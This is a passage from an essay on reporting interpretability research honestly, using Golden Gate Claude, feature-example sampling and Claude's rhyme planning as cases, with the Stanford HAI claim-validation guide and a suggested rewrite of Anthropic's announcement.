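If the head carried the instruction to add, moving its activations from an addition prompt into a subtraction prompt should make the model add. The move made the first prompt's answer about 3.4 times as likely, but when both prompts asked for the same operation, it made that answer about 3.8 times as likely. The head was evidently carrying general context from one prompt to the other. Without the second comparison, the first result would have looked like evidence that the head carried the instruction.

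Quirke ran the full test on about eight of 15 combinations of model and task and found no clean transfer. This doesn't rule out the existence of such an instruction in the models. In a check of the method, a pattern known to work raised success on one task from 27% to 80% when the prompt left the task unclear, but had no effect when the prompt explicitly asked for something else.

Golden Gate Claude does fairly well by this standard, because the bridge feature's label held up in conversations where the feature was normally inactive, and the public could ask the model anything. But everyone was testing the same model. *The Eiffel Tower Llama* (Louapre, 2025) describes an attempt to produce the same effect in an open model with a different landmark, which Louapre found "not as easy as one might think." When Louapre began, nobody was known to have publicly reproduced the demo in the 18 months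 since its release. A company could tell the public when it has tried a method on only one model.

### Show random examples beside the best ones

*Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable* (Lan, Oozeer and colleagues, 2026) recommends testing a claim on random or complete data and reporting the cases where it fails. Templeton and colleagues at Anthropic partly did this in 2024. They illustrated each feature with texts chosen from the 20 that activated it most strongly, but readers could click through to a larger random sample. They also called one example, about the capital of the state where Kobe Bryant played basketball, "somewhat cherry-picked," and said that other prompts had given less interesting results.

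The way researchers draw a sample can still mislead. *Comments on Anthropic's Scaling Monosemanticity* points out that Anthropic took examples from evenly spaced levels of activation. Suppose a feature is active on 1,000 pieces of text, with 900 in the weakest fifth of its activation range and ten in the strongest. Showing five examples from each fifth would make weak and strong activations look equally common, whereas a random sample of ten would usually contain about nine weak examples and no strong ones.

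One simple remedy, suggested in the notes, is to print each level's share of all activations beside its examples. One reader replied that strong activations deserve more weight because removing them changes the model's predictions more. That is a good reason to also publish a share weighted by strength, but it doesn't justify leaving out the unweighted share.

### A guide for policymakers

People who read about a demonstration can also check whether the claim matches the evidence. Salaudeen, Reuel and colleagues (2025), in *Validating Claims About AI*, wrote a guide to doing this for policymakers, published by Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI. It has three steps:

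1. Decide whether the claim is about something measurable, such as accuracy at arithmetic, or something abstract, such as intelligence.
2. State exactly what the claim is.
3. Check whether the evidence supports it.

For the third step, they suggest asking whether the test covers the relevant cases, agrees with an accepted standard, measures the intended concept and holds up in other settings. They also ask about the consequences of how people use the result.

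GPQA, for example, is a test with 448 graduate-level science questions. A high score mostly supports the claim that a model can answer multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry. It doesn't support a claim that the model has general graduate-level reasoning, because GPQA doesn't test reasoning outside science.

Salaudeen and colleagues concentrate on claims about what AI can do, but the same steps work for Anthropic's claim that Claude plans its rhymes. Planning is abstract. The researchers could measure whether a feature for a rhyming word was active before the line began, and whether changing that feature changed the line. The claim could then mean several things:

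| Claim | Does the evidence support it? |
|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Haiku sometimes picks out a rhyming word in advance and writes toward it | Yes. Adding a feature for a chosen word in 25 random poems made Haiku end on that word 70% of the time |
| Claude plans its rhymes | Partly. The researchers found planned words in about half of the poems they examined, all by one model |
| AI models plan ahead | Not by itself. Rhymes from one model say little about other models or tasks |

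One of the guide's questions can't be answered here because there is no accepted test for planning inside a model. A policymaker could still use the table to ask a company which version of the claim it means.

Salaudeen and colleagues also want governments to require developers to state which claims their tests are meant to support, and why the tests support them, before anyone uses their AI systems in critical areas such as healthcare.

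### Rewriting the Golden Gate announcement

Anthropic wrote in *Golden Gate Claude* that the altered model mentions the bridge in its replies to "most queries", but gave no count. The company's central claim was that finding and altering features made it more confident that it was beginning to understand how language models work.

This version of the claim is illustrative, and Anthropic did not write it:

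> We found a pattern inside Claude 3 Sonnet that is strongest on text about the Golden Gate Bridge. In this version of Claude, we hold that pattern far above its normal level, without retraining the model or telling it to talk about the bridge. It now brings up the bridge in most conversations, but we haven't measured how often. You could get similar answers by asking ordinary Claude to keep mentioning the bridge, and we haven't tested which method works better. The experiment shows that this pattern can change what Claude writes. We don't know whether Claude normally uses it the same way, what else the change affects, or how many of the millions of other patterns we found would work as well.

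The rewrite is about as long as the paragraph it would replace. It keeps Anthropic's accurate point that nobody had retrained Claude or told it to pretend, but drops the word "surgical."

Two of its sentences admit to missing measurements, and a modest experiment could have supplied them. Anthropic could have put the same 200 randomly chosen questions to the altered model, to ordinary Claude, and to ordinary Claude with an instruction to mention the bridge. If the altered model had mentioned it in 170 replies, the rate would be 85%, with a margin of error of

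1.96 × √(0.85 × 0.15 / 200) ≈ 0.05

or about five percentage points. Anthropic would also have needed to check that the replies still answered the questions, since a model that only repeats "Golden Gate Bridge" would score 100%.

Finding out how often steering succeeds with other features would take more work. Templeton and colleagues would have had to choose features at random and decide beforehand what counted as success, instead of starting from cases where steering already worked.

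### What this would cost

News outlets may drop the caveats anyway. Nobody seems to have measured how often they do, but the coverage of circuit tracing suggests that reporters are more likely to repeat a caveat from a company's post than one from its paper. Putting the limit in the claim itself also helps, because a reporter can easily cut a separate paragraph about limitations, but "Claude planned ahead in about half of the poems we examined" is harder to quote without the limit.

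Careful claims may also attract less attention. "Claude sometimes plans its rhymes" is a duller headline than "Claude plans its rhymes". Golden Gate Claude would probably have lost very little attention this way, because people enjoyed it for its ridiculous answers. A company that uses its research to recruit staff or win customers could lose more if its competitors are less careful.

The demand on researchers' time is clearer. Lan and colleagues note that researchers are under pressure to publish new papers and gain little prestige from checking existing results. They propose an online platform where people could post failed experiments, replications and criticisms at any time and get credit for them, but they hadn't yet recruited users for it. They also warn that exhaustive tests may be too expensive on the largest models, the ones the public most wants to know about.

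Stephen Casper's advice to write defensively has the same drawback. Readers would also soon skip the warnings if every post ended with the same list. Lin and Liu foresee this problem with their own proposal and suggest that reviewers learn to tell real assumptions from boilerplate. A company writing for the public has no such reviewers, so it would do better to state only the one or two limits most likely to change a reader's mind.
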